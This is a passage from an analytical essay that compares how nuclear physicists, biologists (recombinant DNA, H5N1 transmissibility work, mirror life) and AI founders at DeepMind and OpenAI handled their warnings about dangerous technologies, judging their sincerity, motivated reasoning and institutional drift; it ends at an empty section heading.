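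His main reason, and a serious one, was the Soviet Union. The Soviets had started their own programme by 1949, and Garwin and Gottfried note that, according to the memoirs of the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, Soviet leaders would never have agreed to a ban. But the American programme may also have helped the Soviet one. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*, Bethe said that British scientists had worked out their own hydrogen bomb by studying radioactive debris from a Soviet test in 1955, and succeeded three years later. The Soviets had also succeeded three years after the first American test, so he found it plausible that they had learned from American debris in the same way.

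Bethe didn't know whether America's test of the bomb had helped the Soviets build their own, and they may well have found the design themselves. America had built the bomb partly because the Soviets might. If testing it did help them, that help is an example of the added risk in the net-risk test.

Bethe was plainly sincere. In a secret history he wrote in 1954, with no public audience to impress, he called developing the hydrogen bomb "a calamity". The best explanation of his conduct is that he had a sincere strategy and revised it as the facts changed, probably with some motivated reasoning. He remembered the months after the breakthrough as a happy time when everyone at Los Alamos was working together again, which would have made it easier for him to find reasons to join in. Garwin and Gottfried quote him saying much the same about himself: "sometimes I wish I were more consistent an idealist".

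Selection had also changed Los Alamos, because many senior scientists had gone back to universities after the war and some who objected to the hydrogen bomb refused to work on it. When Bethe visited in April 1950 to defend the advisers' decision, he met "almost universal hostility", he recalls in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (1989). A poll there would have found much more support for the bomb than a poll of everyone who knew how to build one.

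### Oppenheimer and the "technically sweet" bomb

Oppenheimer also dropped his opposition in 1951, almost as soon as he saw the new design. In 1954 the government held a hearing on whether he was a security risk, and his resistance to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges. He testified that the advisers would have written a different report in 1949 if they had known about the later design, because "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it" and argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He said that it had been the same with the atomic bomb.

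Oppenheimer said this while defending himself against the accusation that he had obstructed the bomb, so he had a reason to emphasise how readily he had accepted it. People often quote the remark as a confession that scientists can't resist an elegant problem, and it does match the curiosity Rotblat described. But Oppenheimer may also have been thinking, like Bethe, that the Soviets would soon come up with a design this good.

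The remark is still hard to reconcile with his earlier position. At the same hearing he said that the advisers had objected because they didn't like the weapon, not because they thought it couldn't be made. A working design ended the argument, when it should have made their objection more urgent, since the weapon they feared was now much more likely to exist.

Insincerity is a poor explanation, because Oppenheimer lost his security clearance and his influence in government partly because of his opposition. Motivated reasoning fits better, though the motive would have been the appeal of the problem rather than money. But his views moved in both directions over the years, which suggests that he was partly responding to events.

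### Where the comparison with AI founders fails

The physicists started work during a war against a government that was murdering millions of people and would probably have used an atomic bomb if it had had one. This gave them a stronger reason to build than any AI founder has had. They also had less freedom, because the law required secrecy and most couldn't warn the public until after Hiroshima. AI founders can publish what they know about their systems' dangers, except for details that would help someone misuse the systems.

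The government paid for the bomb and decided how to use it. Szilard could write a petition but couldn't stop a bombing, whereas the head of an AI company can delay a release or cancel a project. Founders' responsibility for what happens therefore resembles Groves's at least as much as Szilard's, and they lack Groves's excuse that he was carrying out the orders of an elected president.

The Manhattan Project had no shareholders and made nobody a billionaire, yet its scientists found it hard to stop when their original reason for building the bomb had gone. Curiosity, loyalty and careers kept them working, so we should expect stopping to be at least as hard for founders who also have investors to satisfy. The Chicago committee expected people to argue that the public would want "a return for their money" after paying so much for the bomb, and replied that voters would understand if a weapon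 made for an emergency was never used. A founder would have more trouble persuading investors to accept a finished system that nobody could sell.

The physicists also knew who their rival was. Rotblat's reason for building the bomb depended on one country's bomb project, so he could tell that it no longer held once that project had ended. An AI founder worried about "someone less careful" may have a dozen rivals in several countries, and when one drops out another can take its place. To have a stopping point like Rotblat's, the founder would need to say which rivals matter and what they would have to do, or not do, for building to stop being justified.

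## What biologists did after they gave warning

The physicists could petition against using the bomb, but the army controlled it. Biologists have sometimes been in a stronger position, because the people who warned about an experiment were also the ones who could do it, and could choose not to. Three groups agreed to stop. The first halt lasted seven months, and one of the people who called for it soon started a company. The second lasted a year, and the third has held so far.

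### Recombinant DNA and Genentech

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues joined pieces of DNA from different sources and put them into bacteria, which copied the new DNA whenever they divided. This technique, known as recombinant DNA, might let bacteria produce human insulin, but it might also let somebody put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had planned a similar tumour-virus experiment in 1971 but postponed it when colleagues objected.

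Berg then organised a public warning, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked other scientists to hold off until an international meeting could assess the dangers. The eleven signatories, including Boyer and Cohen, wanted to halt only the experiments they thought most dangerous. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, these were experiments that used animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that the moratorium was "universally observed".

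The signatories gave up rather little, since they could still use the technique for other experiments. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the technique, naming Cohen and Boyer as the inventors.

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. People often cite the meeting as a model of scientists governing themselves, but *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes the historian Luis Campos calling it "incredibly messy and human". Campos said the scientists didn't start on guidelines until lawyers mentioned who would be liable for a leak.

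The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the agreement into detailed rules in June 1976. Boyer had founded Genentech two months earlier with Robert Swanson, a 28-year-old investor. They put in $500 each. Genentech sold shares to the public in October 1980, and by the end of the first day Boyer's stake was worth about $66 million.

At least four other signatories later founded or advised biotechnology companies. Berg co-founded DNAX in 1980, Cohen advised Cetus, and David Baltimore and Ronald Davis advised Collaborative Research. None of this contradicts the letter, which asked for a delay and never claimed that recombinant DNA threatened humanity's survival. Boyer therefore has much less to explain than an AI founder who has warned of extinction. But several signatories now stood to gain if the government relaxed the rules.

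The NIH substantially relaxed its guidelines for recombinant DNA research from January 1979 and again in the early 1980s. It had scientific reasons. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, experts on infection concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a germ that could cause an epidemic. NIH scientists also put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice rarely became infected, and the bacteria were far less dangerous to them than the virus itself.

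The timing is less reassuring, because the scientists published the mouse results in March 1979, after the first big relaxation of the rules had taken effect, though officials may have heard about the results earlier. Researchers had spent much of 1977 lobbying Congress against a law that would have bound companies as well as universities, and in September 1978 Genentech had announced that its bacteria could make human insulin. The historian Susan Wright argues that industry and international competition influenced the rules much more than the official account suggests.

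Some scientists with no company to protect also came to oppose the restrictions, which suggests that commercial interest was not the only reason for the opposition. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, ran a research laboratory and had signed the 1974 letter, but he turned against the restrictions and publicly regretted signing. Scientists like him had a motive of their own, because they wanted to get on with their experiments, and many of them thought the danger had been exaggerated. The evidence probably justified relaxing the rules, while money and impatience made it happen sooner and helped to prevent a law.

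Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA in the 50 years since, so relaxing the rules seems to have been right. The weakened rules were still in force in August 2026, when NIH's *Request for Comment* proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biological hazards and cuts paperwork for low-risk research.

### Making bird flu spread

By 2011 H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each reported making a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier altered the virus, then passed it from ferret to ferret ten times until it could spread without contact. Kawaoka combined a mutated bird flu protein with the 2009 swine flu virus.

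When Fouchier was drawing attention to his research, he told the journal *Science* that his virus was probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make. A few months later, a US advisory board wanted to keep the details secret. Fouchier wanted permission to publish them, and he emphasised that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died. Both statements could be true, but each suited his aim at the time.

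In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause so governments could debate the work. They did not say the experiments had been a mistake, so the pause was more an attempt to reassure the public than a change of mind. The pause ended up lasting a year, and both groups published their papers during it.

When the researchers resumed, they argued that knowing which mutations make the virus spread would help health officials spot a dangerous strain early and prepare vaccines, and that nature might produce such a virus anyway. The second argument is the counterfactual argument again, with nature in place of the careless rival. It is weaker here because a founder can hope that a safe AI will take the place of a dangerous one, while a flu virus in a laboratory does not stop another from evolving in a chicken. The experiment therefore reduces the total risk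 only if people learn enough from it to make up for the chance of a leak.

Estimates of that chance differed enormously. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the public health expert Thomas Inglesby, who both opposed the work, put the risk of starting a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year a laboratory did it. Fouchier replied that an infection in his own laboratory would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. Neither side had seen enough such accidents to measure the rate, and each reached an estimate that supported its position.

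Accidents elsewhere affected policy more than these calculations did. In 2014 American government laboratories exposed staff to anthrax and sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review of each project. By 2019 a panel whose members' names were secret had approved new work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier.

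That year a laboratory working with a modified H5N1 virus at Kawaoka's university also had a safety breach. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, quotes a *Guardian* report that the university did not tell the public or local health officials, and released a possibly exposed worker from quarantine without consulting the state.

President Trump ordered a much broader halt in May 2025. Agencies suspended projects, but the White House missed its September deadline for a permanent policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts of the policy, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The policy appeared in July 2026 and replaced four earlier sets of rules, from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

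The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for work that would make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or evade vaccines. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. But researchers make the initial decision about whether their own projects might qualify, and the new review body may audit at most a quarter of the projects they declare harmless. The government acknowledges that it would need a new law to stop privately funded work.

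Scientists disagree about whether the policy will stop the right experiments. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), about half of the 40 projects that officials had paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules for years, thought this policy could be too strict or too lax. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

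### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth almost always uses only one form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, for example, and its DNA of right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

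About 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in February 2019 to suggest ambitious projects for the National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were one of their favourites. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Ornes that everybody thought the idea was cool and that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. The foundation then awarded a group of researchers $4 million to work towards mirror cells, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Chinese and European funders supported related work.

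Mirror molecules attracted researchers because they resist the enzymes that break down ordinary ones, so they might make longer-lasting drugs. Mirror bacteria could manufacture these drugs, and the viruses that ruin ordinary batches of bacteria could not infect them. But that same resistance might make mirror bacteria very hard to stop. Predators find bacteria, and immune systems recognise them, mostly through molecules that fit together like a hand and a glove. Kate Adamala, one of the researchers who shared the 2019 grant, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that the uses that had first attracted her and her colleagues now frightened them.

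McCarty and Moorhouse give an example of how even a slow-growing mirror bacterium could become a disaster. Suppose that one cell escapes and its descendants increase by just 10% a day. After two years there would be:

1.1⁷³⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10³⁰

That is roughly as many as all the bacteria on Earth. The cells would run short of food long before then, but the example shows why slow growth is not very reassuring if nothing kills them.

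Two chemists at Purdue University pointed out in 1992 that escaped mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. Funders and researchers mostly ignored them. The idea received serious attention only after Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks, began supporting research by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT. In February 2022 Esvelt described his fears over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake.

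Relman could not, and neither could the experts he asked. By late 2023 a larger group, including Adamala, was inviting specialists to prove that mirror cells would not be an existential threat. This closely resembles the exercise that reduced bias among the students in the motorcycle case, who had to list the weaknesses of their own side. Some specialists were unworried at first. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, assumed the body could make antibodies against any shape, until he realised it might never detect a mirror bacterium.

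In December 2024 the group published its warning in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report. The 38 authors included Adamala, Glass and Michael Kay, whose laboratory at the University of Utah had described a fully synthetic mirror organism as its ultimate goal. The authors recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed they were safe.

Adamala chose not to renew her grant and stopped working on mirror cells. This was a sacrifice, and she also had to admit publicly that she had missed the danger. But the project had made little progress, partly because of the pandemic, so she was not abandoning a working technology. She and Glass also kept their main interest, building synthetic cells from ordinary molecules. Most experts think those cells would be safe, since natural predators could eat them. However, McCarty and Moorhouse note that most of the difficulty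 of making a mirror cell is in making any synthetic cell at all, and that the same methods could then work for both ordinary and mirror cells.

The paper also left room for mirror drugs. Kay is developing some, and another author, Sebastian Oehm, co-founded a company that works with mirror proteins. This exception suits them, but there is a good reason for it, because a mirror protein can't reproduce. Whether to build a mirror ribosome is a harder choice, since it would assemble mirror proteins and would be an essential part of a mirror cell. Glass and Adamala would stop before anyone builds one. Kay, who could use it to make better drugs, has said he is undecided. This disagreement is a better test for motivated reasoning than the agreement about bacteria, because caution here would require researchers to give up something useful to them.

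Critics have challenged the warning. In "Mirror life is a very, very bad idea" (BBC Science Focus, 2026), the biochemist David Perrin argues that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animals, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms in Texas, expects mirror bacteria to compete badly with natural ones. He compared the warning to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime 30 years later. These objections make a catastrophe less certain, but the case for stopping doesn't require certainty, because researchers can seek most of what mirror bacteria offer in other ways.

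No research group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism now. UNESCO has recommended a worldwide moratorium, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has said it won't fund work leading to mirror microbes, and the American policy of July 2026 bars federal money for creating them. But no country has outlawed building one, and two years is a short test for a technology at least a decade away. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines how the halt might end, with a future drug company promising that its mirror life is "completely safe" and asking everyone to trust it to keep the organisms contained.

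### Why the halts ended differently

| | Recombinant DNA | Bird flu | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the prize | A new industry | Papers, grants and perhaps better preparation for a pandemic | Small, if mirror drugs remain allowed |
| Number of rivals | Many laboratories, then companies | A few laboratories | None known |
| Could outsiders enforce a halt? | Funders could, but not against companies | Funders could, but not against private or foreign work | Funders could, but no law bans it |
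| When the warning came | After the technique worked, before the most feared experiments | After the researchers had made the viruses | At least a decade ahead |
| What happened | Most work resumed after seven months | Work resumed, and later stopped and started with government policy | The halt has held for two years |

How much benefit researchers would have to give up seems to matter a great deal. Oehm points out that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are very dangerous and not very useful, so researchers could give up the bacteria and keep most of the benefit. Boyer could not have given up recombinant DNA and kept the benefit, because he used it to make insulin. AI founders are in Boyer's position, since the abilities that would make an AI system dangerous are largely the ones customers would pay for.

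Rivals make it harder to stop because one person's restraint achieves less. Fouchier and Kawaoka reached similar results independently in the same year, so if either had not done the work, the world would still have had a bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. By contrast, so few scientists wanted to build mirror cells that a large share of them could sign one article.

Outsiders had power in all three cases, but mainly over people who needed public money. In 1976 the NIH could withdraw a university's grants for breaking its rules, but Genentech could choose whether to follow them. American officials stopped bird flu projects in 2014 and again in 2025 without having to persuade the researchers. AI companies raise most of their money from investors and customers, so a government would probably need a law to stop them.

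An early warning helps because nobody has yet built a career or a company on the finished technology, but it is not enough, as the Purdue chemists found. Musk and Altman also warned about superhuman AI long before anyone could build it, and went on to found OpenAI. With mirror life, the warning came early, but the potential reward was also small and there were no active rivals, so we can't tell which of these made the difference.

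We also can't estimate from a few chosen cases how often scientists who warn about a technology manage to stop. If we count mirror life as the only lasting halt of the three, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1% to 91% even if the cases had been picked at random. They weren't, because they are famous for scientists' public warnings, and we rarely hear about a researcher who thought of a dangerous experiment and quietly did something else. The record can look much better or much worse depending on which examples we choose. McCarty and Moorhouse find history "surprisingly encouraging" and mention human cloning and live smallpox, which the world largely agreed to leave alone, but a pessimist could cite the hydrogen bomb.

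## Applying the checks to DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI

Fear of one AI company has repeatedly led people to start another. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they did not want Google, which owned DeepMind, to build AGI first. Musk's co-founders then refused to let him control OpenAI, partly because they feared what he might do with it, and he later founded xAI to compete with them. (Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI.)

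The net-risk test for each company should therefore include the companies that came after it. If DeepMind's founders had applied the test in 2010, they should have counted the danger from any company started to beat theirs as part of the risk they added elsewhere. They couldn't have known who would start one, but they could have guessed that a successful AGI company would attract rivals.

### DeepMind and the terms of its sale

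DeepMind's founders have a good early record but a weak counterfactual argument. Legg was warning of extinction in 2011, before DeepMind had Google's money. But no well-funded rival was close to AGI when DeepMind started, so the founders could not claim to be taking the place of someone more reckless. Legg argued that safety research would stay shaky until people understood how such a system would work. That argument can justify building AI without a rival, but only if the builders learn to make it safe at least as fast as they learn to make it powerful.

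Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. According to *DeepMind and Google*, early investors made a 5,000% return, so Peter Thiel's £1.4 million investment would have become about £70 million. Trusted Reviews' *What is Google DeepMind?* reports that the founders insisted on two conditions for the sale: an ethics and safety board to oversee DeepMind's work, and a ban on military uses of its AI.

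The conditions that DeepMind's founders attached to the sale to Google are fairly good evidence of sincerity, since founders who only wanted money would have had little reason to complicate the deal. They were much weaker as a self-binding commitment, because they depended on Google to keep them, and Google was the company most likely to profit from breaking them.

The Guardian repeatedly asked who sat on DeepMind's ethics board and whether it had met. It got one answer on the record, in January 2016, when Hassabis said that the company had convened the board, that it was "progressing very well" and that it was internal. The board may have done useful work, but outsiders could not find out whether it had ever stopped anything.

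DeepMind's leaders also tried to negotiate a more independent legal structure. According to Fudzilla, Hassabis told staff on a video call in 2021 that the talks were over and that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. DeepMind had little to bargain with. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, estimated in 2018 that it had cost about $250 million to run in 2016, excluding computing power, and nearly all of that had to come from Google. Pfeffer and Salancik thought this kind of dependence would give a supplier power over an organisation.

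Google promised in 2018 not to "design or deploy" AI for weapons or surveillance, but removed the promise in February 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Hassabis co-wrote *Responsible AI*, the Google blog post that announced three new principles. The post said that the technology had evolved and that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", and argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. It did not mention that Google had dropped the weapons pledge.

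Google's remarks about the technology suggest learning and its remarks about competition suggest drift, but competition explains much better why it dropped a weapons pledge. On the same day, Google also added to its rules on catastrophic risks, including the risk of an AI system deliberately undermining human control. Someone worried mainly about extinction could therefore think Google's rules had improved overall, though anyone who had joined DeepMind because of the terms of its sale would have more reason to feel misled.

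In May 2026, the US government named eight companies, including Google, in agreements to use AI on classified military networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori left over DeepMind's military contracts, not over fears of an AI apocalypse. Alex Turner, a researcher who had tried to stop the Pentagon deal from inside, also resigned. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he says Hassabis insisted that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". That might be true since 2025, when Hassabis helped to announce new principles, but those differ from the ones they replaced.

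In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running DeepMind and became its chairman. His successor, who runs daily operations, reports to Google's chief executive. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

DeepMind's loss of independence is a clear case of institutional drift, because it happened in stages and the founders resisted it for years. Drift is a poor explanation for dropping the weapons pledge, which was a deliberate decision that Hassabis publicly defended. He may have honestly changed his mind about what democracies need, or he may have come to believe what his employer needed him to believe. To tell which, we would have to know what he argued inside Google before the decision, and that isn't public.

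### What OpenAI's founders said to each other in 2017

OpenAI's founders kept discussing existential risk in private after launching the company. In September 2017 Brockman took notes on a call in which Sutskever suggested that the mission might be "to minimize ex [existential] risk by building friendly AGI". In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He also called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and said that to keep it they must try their best to remain a nonprofit. He seems to have cared about both the danger and how OpenAI looked, and the two concerns are compatible.

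By then the founders had concluded that they needed far more money. Sutskever explained in June 2017 that researchers had learned to link hundreds of processors to run one enormous experiment quickly, so the smallest cluster that could compete was suddenly 10 to 100 times larger. A month later he estimated that AGI would eventually take up to $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI (2024) says the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, so the hardware alone could cost roughly 70 times what its donors gave.

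That summer, Musk and his co-founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who should control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own more than half the shares. In a timeline of the dispute, OpenAI (2024) quotes him saying he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". The summary there leaves out the end of his sentence, "but this will change quickly", although the full email is reproduced underneath. Musk expected a board of perhaps 16 people on which he would have about a quarter of the influence.

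On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts", which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. They told Musk that his plan would let him become a dictator if he chose to, although OpenAI existed partly to stop Hassabis from becoming one. They admitted that they had let "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that they hadn't objected to Musk's control earlier because they thought their shares were good enough.

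This email is unusually direct evidence of motivated reasoning, because Sutskever and Brockman described how it had worked in their own case. It is also good evidence of their sincerity, since they had previously kept quiet for fear of losing their partners. Musk replied within ten minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Warning people about self-serving bias had no effect in the motorcycle experiment, but Sutskever and Brockman had noticed its effect on a specific decision and then changed that decision.

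Brockman and Sutskever were less sure about Altman. They told him they didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive so much, that his stated reasons had changed, and that they could not fully trust his judgement. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" If two people who worked with Altman could not answer this in 2017, outsiders should be cautious about claiming to know. The next morning Altman told Musk that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Six weeks later, according to Brockman's notes, Altman told him and Sutskever that if the nonprofit wouldn't make them happy, they should "figure out the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose. Altman's view may have changed, or he may have told each audience what it wanted to hear.

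### Brockman's notes, with and without their context

Brockman also kept private notes of his thoughts, and Musk's lawyers quoted them in court. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quoted longer passages and accused Musk of cherry-picking.

| What Musk's lawyers quoted | What the longer passage adds |
|---|---|
| Musk wanted any new entity to be an "essentially" philanthropic endeavour (September) | Musk was asking how to "transition from non-profit" to a B-corp or an ordinary company |
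| "conclusion is we truly want the [for-profit] b-corp" (November) | Sutskever had just said he could "be made happy in the non-profit world" |
| "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (November) | Brockman was deciding what to tell Musk, and planned to say they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went |
| Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" (November) | They still wanted the for-profit "just without him", and "the true answer is that we want him out" |
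| "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" (November) | Musk had just encouraged them to try raising the money themselves |

The context helps OpenAI most with the September call. Musk was discussing how to turn OpenAI into something other than a charity, but his lawyers used the call to suggest that he wanted it to remain one. The context also helps with Brockman's line about a lie. Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit, and Brockman's note reads as though he didn't want to make a promise he might break. OpenAI says that the two men never made that commitment.

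The context makes the passage about honesty look worse. Brockman expected Musk to have a fair complaint, and the missing words show that they were hiding a wish to go ahead without him. OpenAI replies that Musk and his staff knew which structure Brockman and Sutskever preferred. But on 22 September, Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's link to OpenAI, had told him that they wanted to continue with the nonprofit. If nobody corrected that message, he had reason to feel misled for at least some of the autumn. (OpenAI's longer version also has a gap in the middle, so it is still a selection.)

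The last extract is the hardest to interpret. OpenAI says Brockman thought it would be deceptive to accept Musk's terms and then convert without his approval. But the note doesn't mention those terms. In it, Brockman calls converting "without him" morally bankrupt, and OpenAI created a for-profit company 16 months later, after Musk had left. In Brockman's defence, Musk had chosen to resign. Altman also sent him the announcement in advance, and Musk asked only that the company make clear he had no financial interest in it. OpenAI says it offered him shares several times.

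In another note from 2017, which the court made public, Brockman asked what would get him to $1 billion. The note shows that he had a financial motive, but a selfless person would also have considered a for-profit because the company needed computing power. The notes fit a sincere man with a financial motive better than they fit a cynic, who would have had no reason to lecture himself in private about honesty.

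### Did the mission need billions?

OpenAI's main defence is that its mission required billions of dollars a year, which donors would not give. The evidence supports the claim about cost. Musk himself told the founders in December 2018 that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", and Microsoft later invested $13 billion. Brockman had reported that the people he approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

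The need was less urgent than this suggests. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his notes that OpenAI could need at most $150 million for 2018, and that more money "wouldn't make us move faster" at that point. Altman had also suggested to Zilis that one donor might give $100 million if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, though the donor hadn't committed. OpenAI could perhaps have run on gifts for another year or two. It would still have needed a plan for later, and it is easier to agree on who controls a company before it becomes very valuable.

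The defence also depends on what the mission was. In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI committed itself to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The draft that Altman sent to Musk says OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve this. A small nonprofit could in principle have done that by publishing safety research and advising governments. OpenAI rejected this option in the charter, arguing that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It needed billions of dollars only if that premise was true. The premise may be true, but people who had always wanted to build AGI had a strong reason to accept it.

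We can use the earlier net-risk example to compare the two versions of OpenAI. Suppose the risk is 20% if others build alone and 10% if OpenAI's system decides the outcome. A small lab that lives on donations has a 2% chance of deciding it and doesn't speed up anyone else, so the total risk is:

0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 20% = 19.8%

If investors' money raises OpenAI's chance of deciding the outcome to 25%, becoming commercial reduces the overall risk only if it adds less than about 3.1 percentage points to the risk from everyone else. If pressure from investors also makes OpenAI less careful, so that its own system carries a 15% risk, the limit falls to 1.4 points.

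Karpathy saw a version of this trade-off in January 2018. He warned that investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". But he thought that a lab that published all its research and was too poor to compete might make things worse by helping Google "for free". So the small nonprofit might also have added some risk, unless it had been more selective about what it published.

OpenAI sped up its rivals. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months Google had launched a competing chatbot and merged its two main AI laboratories under Hassabis. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) describes Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. In August 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff, "We have to accelerate all this work." OpenAI's founders had set it up eleven years earlier so that Google would not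 be the one to build AGI. Google would presumably have developed chatbots eventually, so we can't say how much OpenAI added to the risk by speeding it up, but a founder estimating that amount could not reasonably put it at zero.

### OpenAI's promises and its later conduct

In its charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter's example of when this might apply was a project with a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

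OpenAI promised to stop competing and help a rival that shares its values if that rival gets close to AGI first. A company that wanted only to win would not volunteer such a rule, so the promise is some evidence that the founders meant what they said about races. But OpenAI decides which rivals share its values, how close they are and whether they are ahead. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote in August 2026 that he felt AGI was "close at hand", and nobody at OpenAI offered to stop competing and help him. OpenAI can answer that Google isn't ahead, or isn't the sort of project the promise covers. It could say this about any rival, so the promise barely constrains it.

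In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Its first investors could make up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond the caps would belong to the nonprofit. The draft announcement is useful for measuring drift because it was so specific:

| In the 2019 draft | What happened later |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had not simply become a for-profit because it feared "giving up our mission" | It turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025 |
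| The nonprofit would own all returns above the caps | The nonprofit holds 26% of the shares, and the caps have gone |
| OpenAI would focus on new technology, "not commercial products" | It had more than $20 billion in revenue in 2025 |
| The nonprofit's board would control the company | The board dismissed Altman in 2023 and lost |

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. Microsoft had offered to hire him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow him. Many of them would soon be able to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion.

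Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, conclude that commercial interests prevailed. They are probably right about who had the power, since a board can't run an AI company without computers or staff. It is less clear that the board was defending safety. A law firm hired by OpenAI found that trust had broken down, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development were not the cause. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Staff may also have backed Altman because the board had barely explained itself. Still, the last attempt to overrule OpenAI's chief executive is not encouraging, because Altman was reinstated and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

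Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman and then changed his mind. He left in May 2024, as did Jan Leike, who led a team with him on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but disbanded the team after they left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That August a former colleague, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. Even if a quarter of OpenAI's staff normally left each year, a team of 30 would have less than a 1% chance of losing 14 or more people in a year.

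Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI and made the count himself. But his testimony deserves weight because he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, expecting this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares. The departures probably also caused further drift, because the people who left were those most likely to object to the next change. Several joined Anthropic, so some may have left for a better offer as well as because they had lost confidence in OpenAI.

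### The restructuring and the wording of the mission

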